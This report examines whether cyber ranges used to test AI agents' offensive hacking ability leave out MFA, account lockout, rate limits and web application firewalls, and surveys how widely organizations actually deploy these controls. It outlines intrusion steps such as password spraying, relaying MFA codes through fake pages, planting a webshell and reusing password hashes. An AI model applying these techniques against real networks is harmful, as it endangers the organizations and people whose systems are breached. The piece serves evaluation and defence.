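# How widely organizations use MFA, account lockout, web application firewalls and rate limits, and how cyber ranges compare

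## What cyber ranges leave out, and which controls are in dispute

A cyber range is a simulated network of machines and services for practising or testing attacks and defences. Most ranges imitate a company's network, with Windows and Linux computers, a directory of user accounts, servers, databases, and firewalls that split the network into segments. Security teams trained on ranges long before anyone tested AI systems on them. *ARENA* (2026) describes how ranges grew from fixed training environments for human operators into programmable platforms that can run an attack campaign automatically. Governments and AI companies now use them to test how far an AI agent, meaning a language model that issues commands and uses hacking tools, can get through a network without human help.

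Critics of these tests say that ranges omit defences that real companies have. Four common defences are at issue here. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password at login. Account lockout blocks an account after a set number of failed logins, either for a time or until someone resets it. A rate limit caps how many requests or login attempts a service accepts from one source, or for one account, in a given time. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests before they reach a website and blocks or logs those that look like attacks. How much the absence of these defences from a range matters depends on how many real organizations have them.

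### Why a score on a range carries weight

Testers can rarely let an AI agent attack a working company, so they need a substitute. The older kind is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the player scores by finding a secret string on a vulnerable server. AI testers liked this format because grading takes a single text comparison.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release, started with CTFs and then moved most of this work to ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it moved because a CTF is at best a handful of Linux containers that can all reach one another, with few false trails and almost never any monitoring. Attacking a corporate network, by contrast, involves a lot of dull reconnaissance, dead ends and backtracking, and a weakness found in one segment may only be useful in another. Ghanem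 expected to learn most about how models compare with human attackers from these dull parts. He wanted the results to inform both regulation and advice to defenders.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards the result as support for OpenAI's own rating of the newer model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier in the company's risk framework. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments. A company that follows this advice is changing its plans partly because of a result on a simulated network, so it has reason to ask how closely that network resembles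 its own.

### The complaint

The strongest version of the complaint is that leaving obstacles out of a simulation overstates the attacker's chance of success, because an intrusion requires getting past all of them. If p₁ is the chance of passing the first obstacle, p₂ is the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on, then the chance of a complete intrusion is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Leaving an obstacle out sets its p to 1. For example, if there are four obstacles and each stops half of the attackers who reach it (invented numbers), one attacker in sixteen succeeds, but every attacker succeeds in a simulation that omits all four.

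Repetition makes the distortion worse, and an agent can easily keep trying for days. Guessing a password ten thousand times is a sound plan on a range where accounts don't lock, services don't throttle requests and alarms have no consequences. In a company with lockout, the same plan freezes the account after a few guesses and may also alert someone. A range without these controls could therefore reward behaviour that would fail outside it.

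The arithmetic is correct, but the invented halves overstate the defender's protection because real controls overlap. Someone who steals the cookie that keeps an employee logged in bypasses the password check, the lockout counter and the MFA prompt at once, so the three controls can amount to a single obstacle.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental support for the general point. The researchers object that on a conventional range "vulnerable machines sit idle" and the exercise becomes a puzzle with a fixed solution. They ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders, and the defenders cut its success rate to between 0 and 55 per cent. The defenders hardened machines and responded to the intruder in real time, so the results are relevant to active defence but hardly at all to MFA or WAFs. The team includes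 employees of a security vendor and of a company that sells ranges.

Most of the critics have active defence in mind. The most quoted caveat comes from the testers, in AISI's April 2026 post about an Anthropic model, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The post says that AISI's ranges lack "security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling". It adds that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI planned harder ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software on each machine that flags or stops suspicious activity) and real-time incident response, which suggests that "defensive tooling" meant mainly tools for catching an intruder.

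RAND, the American research organization, made the same argument two months later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) wrote that tests likely need "active defenders of systems who can detect and counter an attack". They acknowledged that such tests cost much more to build and that the outcome would depend on the defenders' skill. David Slater, co-founder of the AI attack-testing company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that testers are very far from measuring whether a model can, "in a real environment, do something dangerous". Slater sells realistic testing, but researchers with no such product to sell make similar concessions about their own work. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), which tested cooperating AI agents on CTF tasks, warns in its limitations section that the lack of active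 defenders may make the results look better than they would on a production network. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) notes that some earlier tests also made the task easier by giving the agent service names, version numbers or hints about the way in, which a real intruder would have to work out.

Few critics name MFA, account lockout, rate limits or WAFs, though two minor sources come close. The security vendor Penligent wrote on its blog that a model that does well on a range might still struggle with a live application whose behaviour depends on identity providers, rate limits and WAFs, among other things. A personal blog post, *ai cyber capabilities cross the 32 step attack line*, lists rate limits and "authentication hardening" among the defences that AISI's result does not cover. "Authentication hardening" could well include MFA and lockout, but the post doesn't specify. The post also says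 that AISI makes this point "directly", but AISI named only defenders, tooling and alerts. The complaint about these four controls therefore comes mostly from commentators, who added it to AISI's more general caveat. It still deserves an answer, because the controls are cheap and familiar, and anyone who has used MFA might assume that every company has all four.

### One login and one web request

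Each control acts at a particular point, which is easiest to see by following an attacker's traffic. Suppose someone with a list of employee names tries to log in to a company's email from a rented server. The order of the steps varies a little between products, but it usually goes like this:

1. The attempt arrives at the login service. A rate limit counts recent attempts from that address, or for that account, and refuses more once the count passes the cap.
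2. The identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID that handles logins for many applications, looks up the account. If earlier failures have locked it, the provider refuses even the correct password.
3. The provider checks the password. A wrong one adds to the account's failure count.
4. If the password is right and MFA applies, the provider asks for the second proof, such as a code or a tap on a phone.
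5. If that succeeds too, the provider issues a session token, a piece of data that the browser presents to the email system and other applications from then on. Until the token expires, whoever holds it can generally get in without repeating steps 3 and 4.

Lockout and rate limits both restrict how many passwords an attacker can try. If a rule locks an account for 15 minutes after ten failures, an attacker gets about 40 guesses an hour on that account, or 960 a day. With no limit and a server that can answer 100 attempts a second, the attacker gets 8.6 million a day. The usual way around lockout is password spraying, trying one common password on every account before trying another. In a company with 5,000 accounts, one round of spraying gives the attacker 5,000 guesses, and no account records more than one failure. A rate limit on the source address will catch spraying from a single machine,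 but attackers who can spread their attempts over thousands of addresses may stay under that limit too.

With MFA, a correctly guessed password is not enough to log in. How much protection this adds depends on the second proof. A typical phone app computes a six-digit code from a stored secret and the current time, and the code changes every 30 seconds. A fake login page can ask the victim for the code and pass it to the real site before it expires. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a passkey or a smart card, uses cryptography to prevent this. With a passkey, the browser ties the response to the address of the site that requested it, so a response given to a fake page doesn't work on the real site.

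Attackers can also get in through a web request. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a crawler, a program that searches a website for pages and input fields, finds a forgotten page at /debug/run. The attacker sends that page a request with a command in one of its parameters, and the server runs the command. The attacker then installs a webshell, a small script on the server that runs further commands on request. This gives the attacker a foothold, which is the first working access to a machine or account inside a network.

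Two of the four controls could have interfered with the attack. A rate limit might have slowed the crawler, which typically sends far more requests than a human visitor. A WAF would have checked the request against its rules for typical attack patterns, then blocked it, logged it or let it through. The command in the example is "id", which displays the current user's identity on a Linux machine. Those two letters appear in many legitimate web requests, so a general-purpose rule could easily miss the command. A longer, more unusual command would be more likely to trigger a rule.

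MFA and lockout could not have stopped the web server attack, because nobody logged in. A WAF would do little to stop the email login, since a single attempt with a stolen password looks like any other login. A company that neglects either MFA or its web server is therefore still open to one of these attacks, however well it handles the other.

### Before and after the foothold

The attack in Liu and colleagues' example continues inside the network. The intruder gains full control of the web server, gets past its antivirus software, moves on to an application server, a database server and a jump host (a machine that administrators use to reach the others), and ends with control of the whole cluster. The WAF and the rate limits on the public login page mainly control entry. The WAF normally stands between the internet and the website, so traffic between internal machines doesn't pass through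 it, and the login page's rate limits don't apply to that traffic either.

MFA and lockout are also mainly entry controls, but they can still act after an intruder has gained a foothold. A company can require MFA to log in to the jump host. Active Directory, the Microsoft service that holds the user accounts in most Windows networks, can lock an account after failed logins from inside the network as well as outside. Intruders can get around both controls with a captured password hash, the scrambled form in which a system stores a password. They can test guesses against the hash on a separate computer, where failed guesses don't count toward a lockout. On many Windows networks, the hash alone is enough to log in to other machines without an MFA prompt. The controls that act mainly at this stage are endpoint protection, barriers between network segments, separate workstations for administrators,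 and people watching the logs.

The chance that an attacker takes over a company's network is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over once in. Ghanem told a questioner in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed initial access because attackers have plenty of ways to get it. Such a range measures only the second chance, and adding a WAF at its outer edge would not change the score, because the agent starts behind it. If an agent takes over the range every time, but only one attempt in twenty at a real company gets a foothold, the overall chance is 5 per cent, and it would be a mistake to read the range score as the overall chance. AISI avoided this mistake in April 2026 by limiting its conclusion to weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained".

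Missing MFA on an internal administrator's login, by contrast, can inflate the score directly, because the agent would have met that control after the starting point. Zero Energy, the newest range, has single sign-on (one login for many applications), but Zorz notes that it has no cloud identity provider, which is where many real companies apply their MFA and login limits. A configuration error also put the models roughly in the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. Thesis9 reports that AISI's next version will test starts from outside and from inside separately. Only the outside start can show how entry controls affect an agent's chances.

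Some real companies evidently lack working versions of the defences that ranges leave out, although the discussion above assumes they have them. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that authorized attackers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gained control of the whole Windows domain in both organizations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, so a range with nobody monitoring it would have been a fair model of the other organization. Two organizations are far too few to generalize from, however, and the case concerns detection more than logins.

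The question for the four controls is whether they protect nearly all the logins and websites an attacker would reach, or are patchy enough that a lightly defended range resembles many real networks. Answering it requires measuring coverage within organizations as well as counting how many organizations use each control. A company with MFA on 99 per cent of its 1,000 accounts would truthfully tell a survey that it uses MFA, but an attacker would still have ten accounts to try without it.

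## How coverage is counted

A published percentage usually measures only one of three things, and it is often hard to tell which. Presence is whether an organization uses a control anywhere. Reach is the share of its users, logins or systems that the control covers. Enforcement is whether the control blocks an attempt, rather than being optional, exempting some accounts or only writing to a log.

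An invented company has 200 staff accounts, pays for an identity provider and has switched MFA on. Of its employees, 160 have registered a phone app as their second factor. The login policy requires the app for 110 of them and lets the other 50 skip it. Last month all 200 people logged in, about 40 times each, and 30 of the 50 who could skip the app used it at least once. After a successful MFA login, the system doesn't prompt again on the same laptop for several days, so only 1,200 of the month's 8,000 logins involved a prompt.

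| What someone might count | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the company use MFA? | Yes |
| Accounts registered for MFA | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Accounts that used MFA at least once last month | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Accounts that need MFA to log in from a new device | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Logins that involved an MFA prompt | 1,200 of 8,000 (15%) |

All five answers are true, but 55 per cent is the one that matters when an attacker has a stolen password and an unfamiliar computer, because the attacker can also press "skip". The 40 accounts with no registered phone may be even more vulnerable if the system prompts whoever logs in next to register one.

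Counting every account registered for MFA as protected can overstate coverage, because an intruder may have done the registering. Computer Weekly's *WA auditor general flags weak Microsoft 365 security controls across state entities* describes a phishing attack on a senior officer at a Western Australian state entity. The intruder registered their own MFA method on the officer's account using a foreign device, went unnoticed for a month and got A$71,000 in fraudulent invoices paid.

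The other controls can also be only partly in place. A company with ten public websites might have a WAF in front of seven, set to block attacks on three and only log them on four. A lockout rule might cover employees but exempt the accounts that software uses to log in, because locking one would stop a job such as the nightly backup.

### Five stolen passwords

Even a perfectly accurate measure of coverage can mislead if it is an average over many firms. Suppose MFA covers 70 per cent of users overall, and an attacker has valid passwords for five accounts at one firm. The attacker can log in if any of the five lacks MFA, and the overall average doesn't show whether one does.

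If every firm covers a random 70 per cent of its users, an attacker who picks a firm at random and targets five of its accounts has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, chance of finding at least one without MFA. If instead 70 per cent of firms cover all their users and the rest cover none, and all firms are the same size, the chance is 30 per cent, because the attacker has to pick one of the uncovered firms. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. For example, if half of the firms cover 95 per cent of users and the other half cover 45 per cent, average coverage is still 70 per cent and the chance is about 60 per cent.

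In all three cases the attacker can expect 1.5 unprotected accounts among the five. The cases differ in how those accounts cluster, which matters more as the number of passwords grows. With 20 passwords, the chance of finding at least one unprotected account is 99.9 per cent if every firm has random gaps, but still 30 per cent if each firm protects either all of its accounts or none.

The 30 per cent chance of finding no MFA applies to an attacker targeting one particular firm. If an attacker has passwords at ten firms that each use MFA on either all accounts or none, and would accept access to any of them, the chance that at least one has no MFA is 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

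The 83 per cent in the first case also assumes that attackers get hold of passwords at random. Accounts without MFA may well be the neglected ones, such as shared mailboxes and the accounts of people who have left, which are more likely to have old or leaked passwords. If so, 83 per cent is too low. It would be too high at a firm that exempts only accounts with long random passwords, since attackers rarely get hold of those.

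### Sample surveys

The simplest way to find out which controls organizations have is to ask them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) does this every year with the Home Office. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos drew businesses at random from a commercial directory, deliberately over-representing large firms. Interviewers called each business at least seven times unless they reached a clear outcome sooner, and asked for the senior person most responsible for cyber security. They then read out fifteen rules or controls, and the respondent said which ones the organization had.

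The MFA item was "any requirement for two-factor authentication" when people access the network or the applications they use. An organization that requires a code for just one application counts as a yes, so the item measures whether an organization requires MFA at all. None of the fifteen items covers account lockout, rate limits or WAFs (the firewall item is about network firewalls), so the survey has no figures for those three controls.

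Ipsos completed interviews with 2,112 businesses in 18 weeks. The survey excludes sole traders, businesses with no IT or online presence, and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities. Ipsos got an interview from 7 per cent of the business records it used, or 13 per cent after adjusting for unusable and ineligible records. The adjusted rate in the 2020 survey was 27 per cent.

DSIT gives a margin of error of 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points for businesses as a whole, but that covers only random sampling error. As an invented example, suppose 50 per cent of the firms that answered have MFA, compared with 40 per cent of those that didn't. With 13 per cent answering, the true share would be 0.13 × 50 + 0.87 × 40, or about 41 per cent, so the survey's figure would be about nine points too high. Weighting by size, sector and region would remove only the part of the gap that those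 characteristics explain. DSIT says response rates are often a poor guide to nonresponse bias, although the research it relies on mainly concerns consumer surveys.

DSIT also warns that respondents may give answers that flatter their organization, though it has no direct evidence of this. iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* reports on an audit of 18 Australian federal departments and agencies, some of which had overrated their maturity in official self-assessments. Respondents can also understate their protections, for example if the owner of a small firm doesn't know what an outside IT contractor has set up. On balance, a survey of this kind probably overstates how many firms use MFA, and it certainly overstates how many have it on every account.

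Who is surveyed can affect the figures more than any of this. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025) includes a survey on zero trust, a security approach in which no user or device gets automatic access, even from inside the network. Of its 138 participants, 136 had enabled MFA for their users. One question was worded as if participants already had a zero-trust environment, and people who have one are among the least likely to lack MFA.

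*Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) is the first review of the UK survey by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks official statistics against a code of practice. The reviewers found the statistics "clear and insightful" and thought the in-depth interviews added valuable detail. However, they judged that DSIT should communicate uncertainty more clearly, because its presentation of confidence intervals and sample representativeness is too complex. They recommended that DSIT state margins of error plainly, print each group's population size next to its sample size and margin, and look for ways to streamline the long bulletin. They planned to meet DSIT by December 2026 to discuss progress. DSIT's technical report, published a month after the review, has a table of margins and sample sizes but lists population sizes separately.

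These criticisms concern presentation, not whether respondents answer accurately or what the two-factor item measures. The point about margins of error still matters when comparing firms by size. Large firms made up 7 per cent of the business interviews, or about 150 firms, so a result near 50 per cent for them has a margin of roughly eight points, three times the headline margin. DSIT puts the margin for the 49 universities in the sample at 11.9 points.

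### Login records

An identity provider can measure usage from the login records on its own servers, without asking anyone. Data that a system records about its own use is called telemetry. It removes the temptation to give a flattering answer, but someone still has to decide what to count.

*The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (Okta, 2024) measures MFA coverage as the share of users who signed in with MFA during a month. The alternatives it lists include counting the customers that have bought a product with MFA, the tenants (customers' separate environments on the service) that have configured it, or the users who have registered for it. Okta could also have measured use by the share of tenants where anyone used MFA during the month, or by the share of successful logins that involved an MFA challenge. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) put the share of users at 70 per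 cent for January 2025.

In a footnote on administrators, Okta explains that its adoption rate counts any user who logs in to any application with MFA at least once in the month, while its figure for the administrators' console requires MFA at every visit. Someone who uses MFA once for a remote connection and then opens email with only a password all month would count as an MFA user in the adoption rate.

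Counting logins would create the opposite problem, because a remembered laptop produces many logins without an MFA prompt, even though an attacker on an unfamiliar device might be prompted every time. Both measures cover successful logins, nearly all by the account's rightful owner. Learning what would happen to an intruder would require looking at the policy itself.

Okta thinks its rate slightly underestimates its customers' use of MFA because it counts only MFA completed on Okta's own service. It misses people who complete MFA with another identity provider and then pass through to Okta, as some US government employees with smart cards do. The rate is probably too high for organizations in general, however, because every organization in the data has already bought a login service, and Okta says its customers are more likely to apply MFA than those of any competitor. Forgotten accounts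 may also be missing. If a measure includes only people who logged in that month, it leaves out an account that nobody has used for a year, though a thief could still try the password.

Coverage figures can also change when a report changes which customers it counts. Okta's 2024 report gave the arts, entertainment and recreation sector an MFA rate of 53 per cent for January 2024. In the next edition, Liu excluded customers in regulated environments and recalculated the earlier years, giving 63 per cent for the same month. That edition reported 68 per cent a year later, a rise of five points. Comparing 68 per cent with the original 53 per cent would wrongly suggest a rise of 15 points.

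### Scans, audits and incident records

Outside scans don't require a company's cooperation. A scanner sends requests to the company's public internet addresses and examines the replies. Some web application firewalls (WAFs) can be identified by a distinctive header, or by a block page returned when a request looks like an attack. The scan produces a count of websites, and the researcher still has to work out which company owns each one. Internal systems never appear, and sites on a contractor's servers are easy to miss. Scans also miss WAFs that leave no recognizable sign in their replies. They can also count WAFs that aren't in use, since a header may show only that traffic passes through a provider that sells WAFs, even if the customer has left the filter off.

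Scans reveal very little about MFA, because the prompt normally comes after a correct password and the scanner doesn't have one. Testing for lockout would mean repeatedly failing to log in to a real account, which would lock out an employee if the control worked.

Configuration auditors get permission to read the settings, so they come closest to observing enforcement. VAGO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the auditor-general's office of the Australian state of Victoria, covers the Microsoft 365 settings of eight public agencies. No agency had fully implemented all 33 identity controls that the auditors checked. Six still scored above the recommended minimum of 75 per cent on Microsoft Secure Score, an automatic rating of an organization's settings. The rating may not reflect whether another vendor's product implements a control properly. On average, the agencies relied on such products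 or other workarounds for 180 of 1,072 controls.

Assessments this detailed take time, so the sample is small. *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs* (Nurjahan, Eiler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a free university clinic's assessments of 22 small and medium-sized organizations. Students interviewed each client, asked it 93 standard questions, scanned its network, checked its configuration and ran penetration tests (authorized attacks). Each assessment took four to seven weeks, and all 22 took two years.

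The clients had approached the clinic themselves or been referred to it. They may have been more worried or more conscientious than most firms, so it is hard to tell which way this biases the sample. The researchers also worked from a list of 281 confirmed weaknesses. Such a list doesn't show controls that worked properly, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many firms have a given control.

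Government auditors face less of this self-selection, but voluntary official programmes are still prone to it. VAGO reports that 150 Victorian agencies agreed to share their Secure Scores, but only 40 sent any data.

Incident records list what investigators found after a break-in, often including which account the intruder used and whether it had MFA. They omit organizations that kept intruders out or never noticed them, so they tend to exaggerate how common gaps are. Insurers' data has a different bias. *No MFA, No Policy*, a blog post by the vendor Double Octopus, describes a study in which the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared claims with organizations' answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire doubles as an application for cyber insurance, so the data leaves out firms that never applied, and those that did had a reason to say they had the protections it asked about.

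### Firms, users or targets

Turning any of these counts into a percentage requires deciding how much weight to give each organization. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 95 have ten employees each and five have 1,000 each. All five large firms and 38 of the small ones use MFA, so 43 per cent of firms use it, but about 90 per cent of employees work at a firm that does. If only ten of the small firms hold medical records, and three of those ten use MFA, the relevant figure for an extortionist who wants medical records is 30 per cent.

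The Victorian audit contains such a gap. Half of the eight agencies required MFA for all users, yet 94 per cent of the user accounts at the audited agencies, about 617,000, were not registered for it. The first figure measures whether agencies require MFA and the second whether accounts are registered for it, but differences in agency size probably explain much of the gap. The state's Department of Education was one of the eight, and a school system can have more accounts than all the other agencies together.

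DSIT weights its results by firm. Businesses with fewer than ten employees made up 55 per cent of its business interviews but carry 81 per cent of the weight. Those with 250 or more made up 7 per cent of the interviews and carry 1 per cent of the weight, so if every large firm dropped MFA, the headline figure would fall by about a point. Okta counts users, so one customer with 20,000 users affects its figure as much as a thousand customers with 20 each.

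Neither method weights organizations by how much an attacker could gain from them, and there is no agreed way to do so. An organization's size is a rough substitute, and it also helps in choosing a fair comparison for a cyber range. A range with a central directory, several segments and a jump host resembles the network of a medium or large company. The UK headline figure mostly describes firms with fewer than ten people, many of which have no such network, so the survey's results for medium and large businesses are a better match despite their wider margins of error.

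## MFA by organization size and sector in surveys and official audits

Larger UK businesses are more likely to require MFA somewhere. Between August and December 2025, interviewers for DSIT's breaches survey asked organizations whether they had "any" two-factor authentication (2FA, the survey's name for MFA) for their networks or applications. Of all businesses, 47 per cent said yes, compared with 90 per cent of those with 250 or more employees and 43 per cent of those with fewer than ten.

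| Group | Organizations surveyed | Any 2FA |
|---|---|---|
| Micro businesses (1–9 employees) | 1,154 | 43% |
| Small and medium businesses (10–249) | 803 | about 63% (calculated) |
| Large businesses (250 or more) | 155 | 90% |
| All businesses | 2,112 | 47% |
| Registered charities | 1,085 | 38% |
| Primary schools | 273 | 89% |
| Secondary schools | 222 | 86% |
| Further education colleges | 33 | 94% |
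| Universities | 49 | 98% |

The main report gives separate MFA figures for micro businesses (43 per cent) and large ones (90 per cent), and the survey's weights allow an estimate for the firms in between. Micro businesses carry 81 per cent of the weight and large ones 1 per cent, which leaves 18 per cent for small and medium firms. To produce the overall figure of 47 per cent, their combined figure must be about 63 per cent (0.81 × 43 + 0.18 × 63 + 0.01 × 90 ≈ 47). Because the published numbers are rounded, anything from 57 to 68 per cent would fit. Small firms, with 10 to 49 employees, greatly outnumber medium ones, so the estimate mostly describes small firms. The figure for medium firms is probably between 63 and 90 per cent.

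Sampling error matters most for the large firms. With 155 in the sample, a result of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way. The margin for micro businesses is about three points, but their answers may be less reliable because only 3 per cent of their respondents had a job in IT. Across all businesses, 22 per cent of respondents didn't know whether their firm had cyber insurance, and some of them may not have known whether it used 2FA either.

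Small firms lag much further behind large ones on 2FA than on passwords. Among all businesses, 74 per cent had a policy to ensure strong passwords, but only 47 per cent had any 2FA. Among large businesses, the figures were 96 and 90 per cent. Many small firms therefore have a password policy but no second factor to stop a thief who gets hold of a password.

The overall figure rose seven points from 40 per cent a year earlier. Micro businesses make up 81 per cent of the weighted sample, so the rise in their share from 35 to 43 per cent accounts for 6.5 of those points. DSIT describes no significant change among large businesses.

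Charities are less likely than businesses to have 2FA, at 38 per cent. They are also less likely to restrict access to devices they own, at 35 per cent compared with 66 per cent of businesses. Where a charity has neither measure, someone with a volunteer's password could probably log in from any computer.

### From firms to employees

Weighting the same results by employees instead of by firms shows how many people work for an employer that requires 2FA somewhere.

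The government's business population estimates put a little under half of the jobs at UK private employers in large firms, a little under a fifth in micro firms and about a third in the small and medium firms between them. Taking those shares as 48, 18 and 34 per cent gives:

0.48 × 90 + 0.34 × 63 + 0.18 × 43 ≈ 72 per cent

Weighting by employees therefore raises the figure by about 25 points. The weighted figure is probably a little low, because medium firms have a larger share of jobs than of firms and are likely to use 2FA more than small firms do. But if the true figure for large firms were 85 per cent, the weighted figure would fall by 2.4 points. A range of 70 to 75 per cent is reasonable.

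Almost nine in ten of the businesses without any 2FA are micro businesses. Large firms are a tiny fraction of the businesses without it, but they employ about one in six of the people who work at such businesses. The UK has roughly 8,000 large firms, so if 10 per cent have no 2FA, attackers could target several hundred large firms without it. DSIT advises against scaling up results for subgroups because the samples are small, so this number is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

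### Schools, universities and public bodies

State schools are far more likely than businesses to report using 2FA. DSIT's education annex puts primary schools at 89 per cent, up from 78 per cent a year earlier, and secondary schools at 86 per cent. The figures for colleges and universities come from very small samples, with 31 of 33 colleges (94 per cent) and 48 of 49 universities (98 per cent) reporting 2FA. Unlike the business results, these are unweighted and don't have the status of official statistics.

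A primary school is usually about the size of a small business, so size can't explain its much higher 2FA figure. Outside providers may be part of the reason. They handle cyber security for 77 per cent of primary schools, compared with 48 per cent of businesses, and in Northern Ireland one central service runs most school IT. A single provider can turn on 2FA for many schools at once. But this is only a guess, since 64 per cent of small businesses also use an outside provider.

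These figures don't show whether schools require pupils to use 2FA. A school that requires it only for teachers can answer yes while most of its accounts have no MFA.

Universities have a similar problem with the accounts of people who have left. One university told DSIT's interviewers that attackers had used some of its alumni accounts, and that about 150,000 alumni accounts had been idle for years. It has since deleted the idle accounts, but readers could not have learned of them from a yes to the 2FA question.

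DSIT says it left councils, government departments and other public bodies out of the survey because the government typically sets minimum security standards for them and because the survey exists mainly to inform policy on businesses. But a minimum standard doesn't guarantee compliance, and only half of the agencies in the Victorian audit required MFA for all users.

### How adoption spread in the Netherlands

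Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has asked about MFA every year since 2017, so each size of firm can be followed over time. According to its *Use of two-step verification has doubled since 2017*, the share of companies using two-step verification rose from 26 per cent in 2017 to 61 per cent in 2024. The office defines two-step verification as a login that needs a password and a code that changes every session. It says the measure secures logins by customers as well as employees, so a web shop that sends codes to its customers may count even if its staff use only passwords.

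| Employees | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 24% | 42% | 41% | 41% | 48% | 57% |
| 10–50 | 29% | 54% | 60% | 62% | 70% | 76% |
| 50–250 | 48% | 68% | 75% | 81% | 87% | 92% |
| 250 or more | 71% | 87% | 89% | 93% | 96% | 97% |

MFA adoption in each size group seems to trail the next larger group by two to four years. The smallest firms reached 57 per cent in 2024, a level that firms with 10 to 50 employees passed between 2020 and 2021. Firms with 10 to 50 employees reached 76 per cent in 2024, about the same as firms with 50 to 250 employees in 2021. Figures for small firms can therefore go out of date quickly, while the figure for the largest firms has had almost no room to rise since 2022.

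The smaller firms may not keep up this pace. Security Management's *Cybersecuritymonitor 2025*, which carries a summary by the Dutch national cyber security centre, reports that 79 per cent of firms with 10 to 50 employees used MFA in 2025. Their share rose three points in a year, whereas firms with 50 to 250 employees had gained six points from almost the same starting level. Large firms stayed at 97 per cent.

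MFA use rises with firm size in both the Dutch and British figures, but the levels differ. In 2024, 57 per cent of Dutch firms with two to ten employees used MFA, compared with 43 per cent of British micro businesses a year later. Dutch firms may be ahead, although counting customers' logins could explain some of the gap. By contrast, Okta finds that smaller customers of its login service have higher rates than larger ones.

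Small firms that have MFA often have few other protections. In the 2025 survey, Statistics Netherlands asked about twelve precautions, including MFA, antivirus software, encryption, backups and log storage, but not account lockout, rate limits or WAFs. *Fewer cyber incidents among businesses, large enterprises more resilient* reports that 86 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees had at least ten of the twelve, compared with 13 per cent of firms with two to ten employees. Of the smaller firms, 40 per cent had three or fewer.

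Most large Dutch firms have nearly all the precautions on the list, while a substantial minority of very small firms have almost none. A cyber range with no defences is therefore a better model of some small firms than of a typical large one.

### Which sectors have it

The Dutch survey also gives results by sector. In 2024, Statistics Netherlands found two-step verification at these shares of companies:

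| Sector | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 47% | 88% |
| Financial services | 45% | 83% |
| Health and social care | 47% | 80% |
| Specialised business services | 31% | 75% |
| Energy, water and waste management | 34% | 69% |
| Hospitality | 16% | 44% |

Firm size probably explains some of these differences between sectors. Hospitality consists largely of cafés, restaurants and small hotels, and very small firms have the least MFA. A fair test would compare firms of the same size across sectors, such as a hotel and an accountancy firm with 30 employees each.

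The sector categories are also broad. Because each company counts once, the 80 per cent figure for health and social care mostly reflects small practices and care providers, and the figure for hospitals could be well above that. The 69 per cent figure for energy, water and waste management includes waste contractors as well as water companies, so it is a poor estimate for water utilities alone.

Sectors that handle money or personal data still rank near the top of the table, which is consistent with regulation or the sensitivity of the data encouraging MFA. But information and communication firms rank first, perhaps because they have more people who know how to turn it on.

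### Other countries ask different questions

In its common survey of technology use in businesses, the EU asks whether a firm uses authentication based on a combination of at least two authentication mechanisms. This wording is more abstract than the British question, and a manager who types in a code from a phone every morning may not realize that it covers what they do.

According to EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024), a republished Eurostat release, the three most common measures among EU businesses in 2024 were strong passwords (84 per cent), backups in a separate location (79 per cent) and network access control (65 per cent). Biometric login was the least common at 18 per cent. Authentication with a combination of two mechanisms ranked in between, so its share must be between 18 and 65 per cent.

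This survey covers firms with at least ten employees, so its figures should be higher than the British headline figure. It also leaves out finance, health and education, which should lower the result slightly, since finance and health are among the sectors with the most MFA in the Netherlands. Differences between countries are probably much larger than either effect. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2025) reports that 99 per cent of Finnish businesses used at least one security measure in 2024, compared with 72 per cent of Greek ones.

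Spain's figures are much lower than the Dutch ones. INE, the Spanish statistics office, puts the share of firms combining two mechanisms at 35 per cent for those with ten or more employees and 23.4 per cent for what appear to be those with fewer than ten. Both percentages seem to count only firms that have at least one security measure. Only 58.7 per cent of the smaller firms had any, so about 14 per cent of all smaller firms (0.587 × 23.4) would combine two mechanisms. Some of the gap between Spain and the Netherlands is probably real and some comes from the wording, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two.

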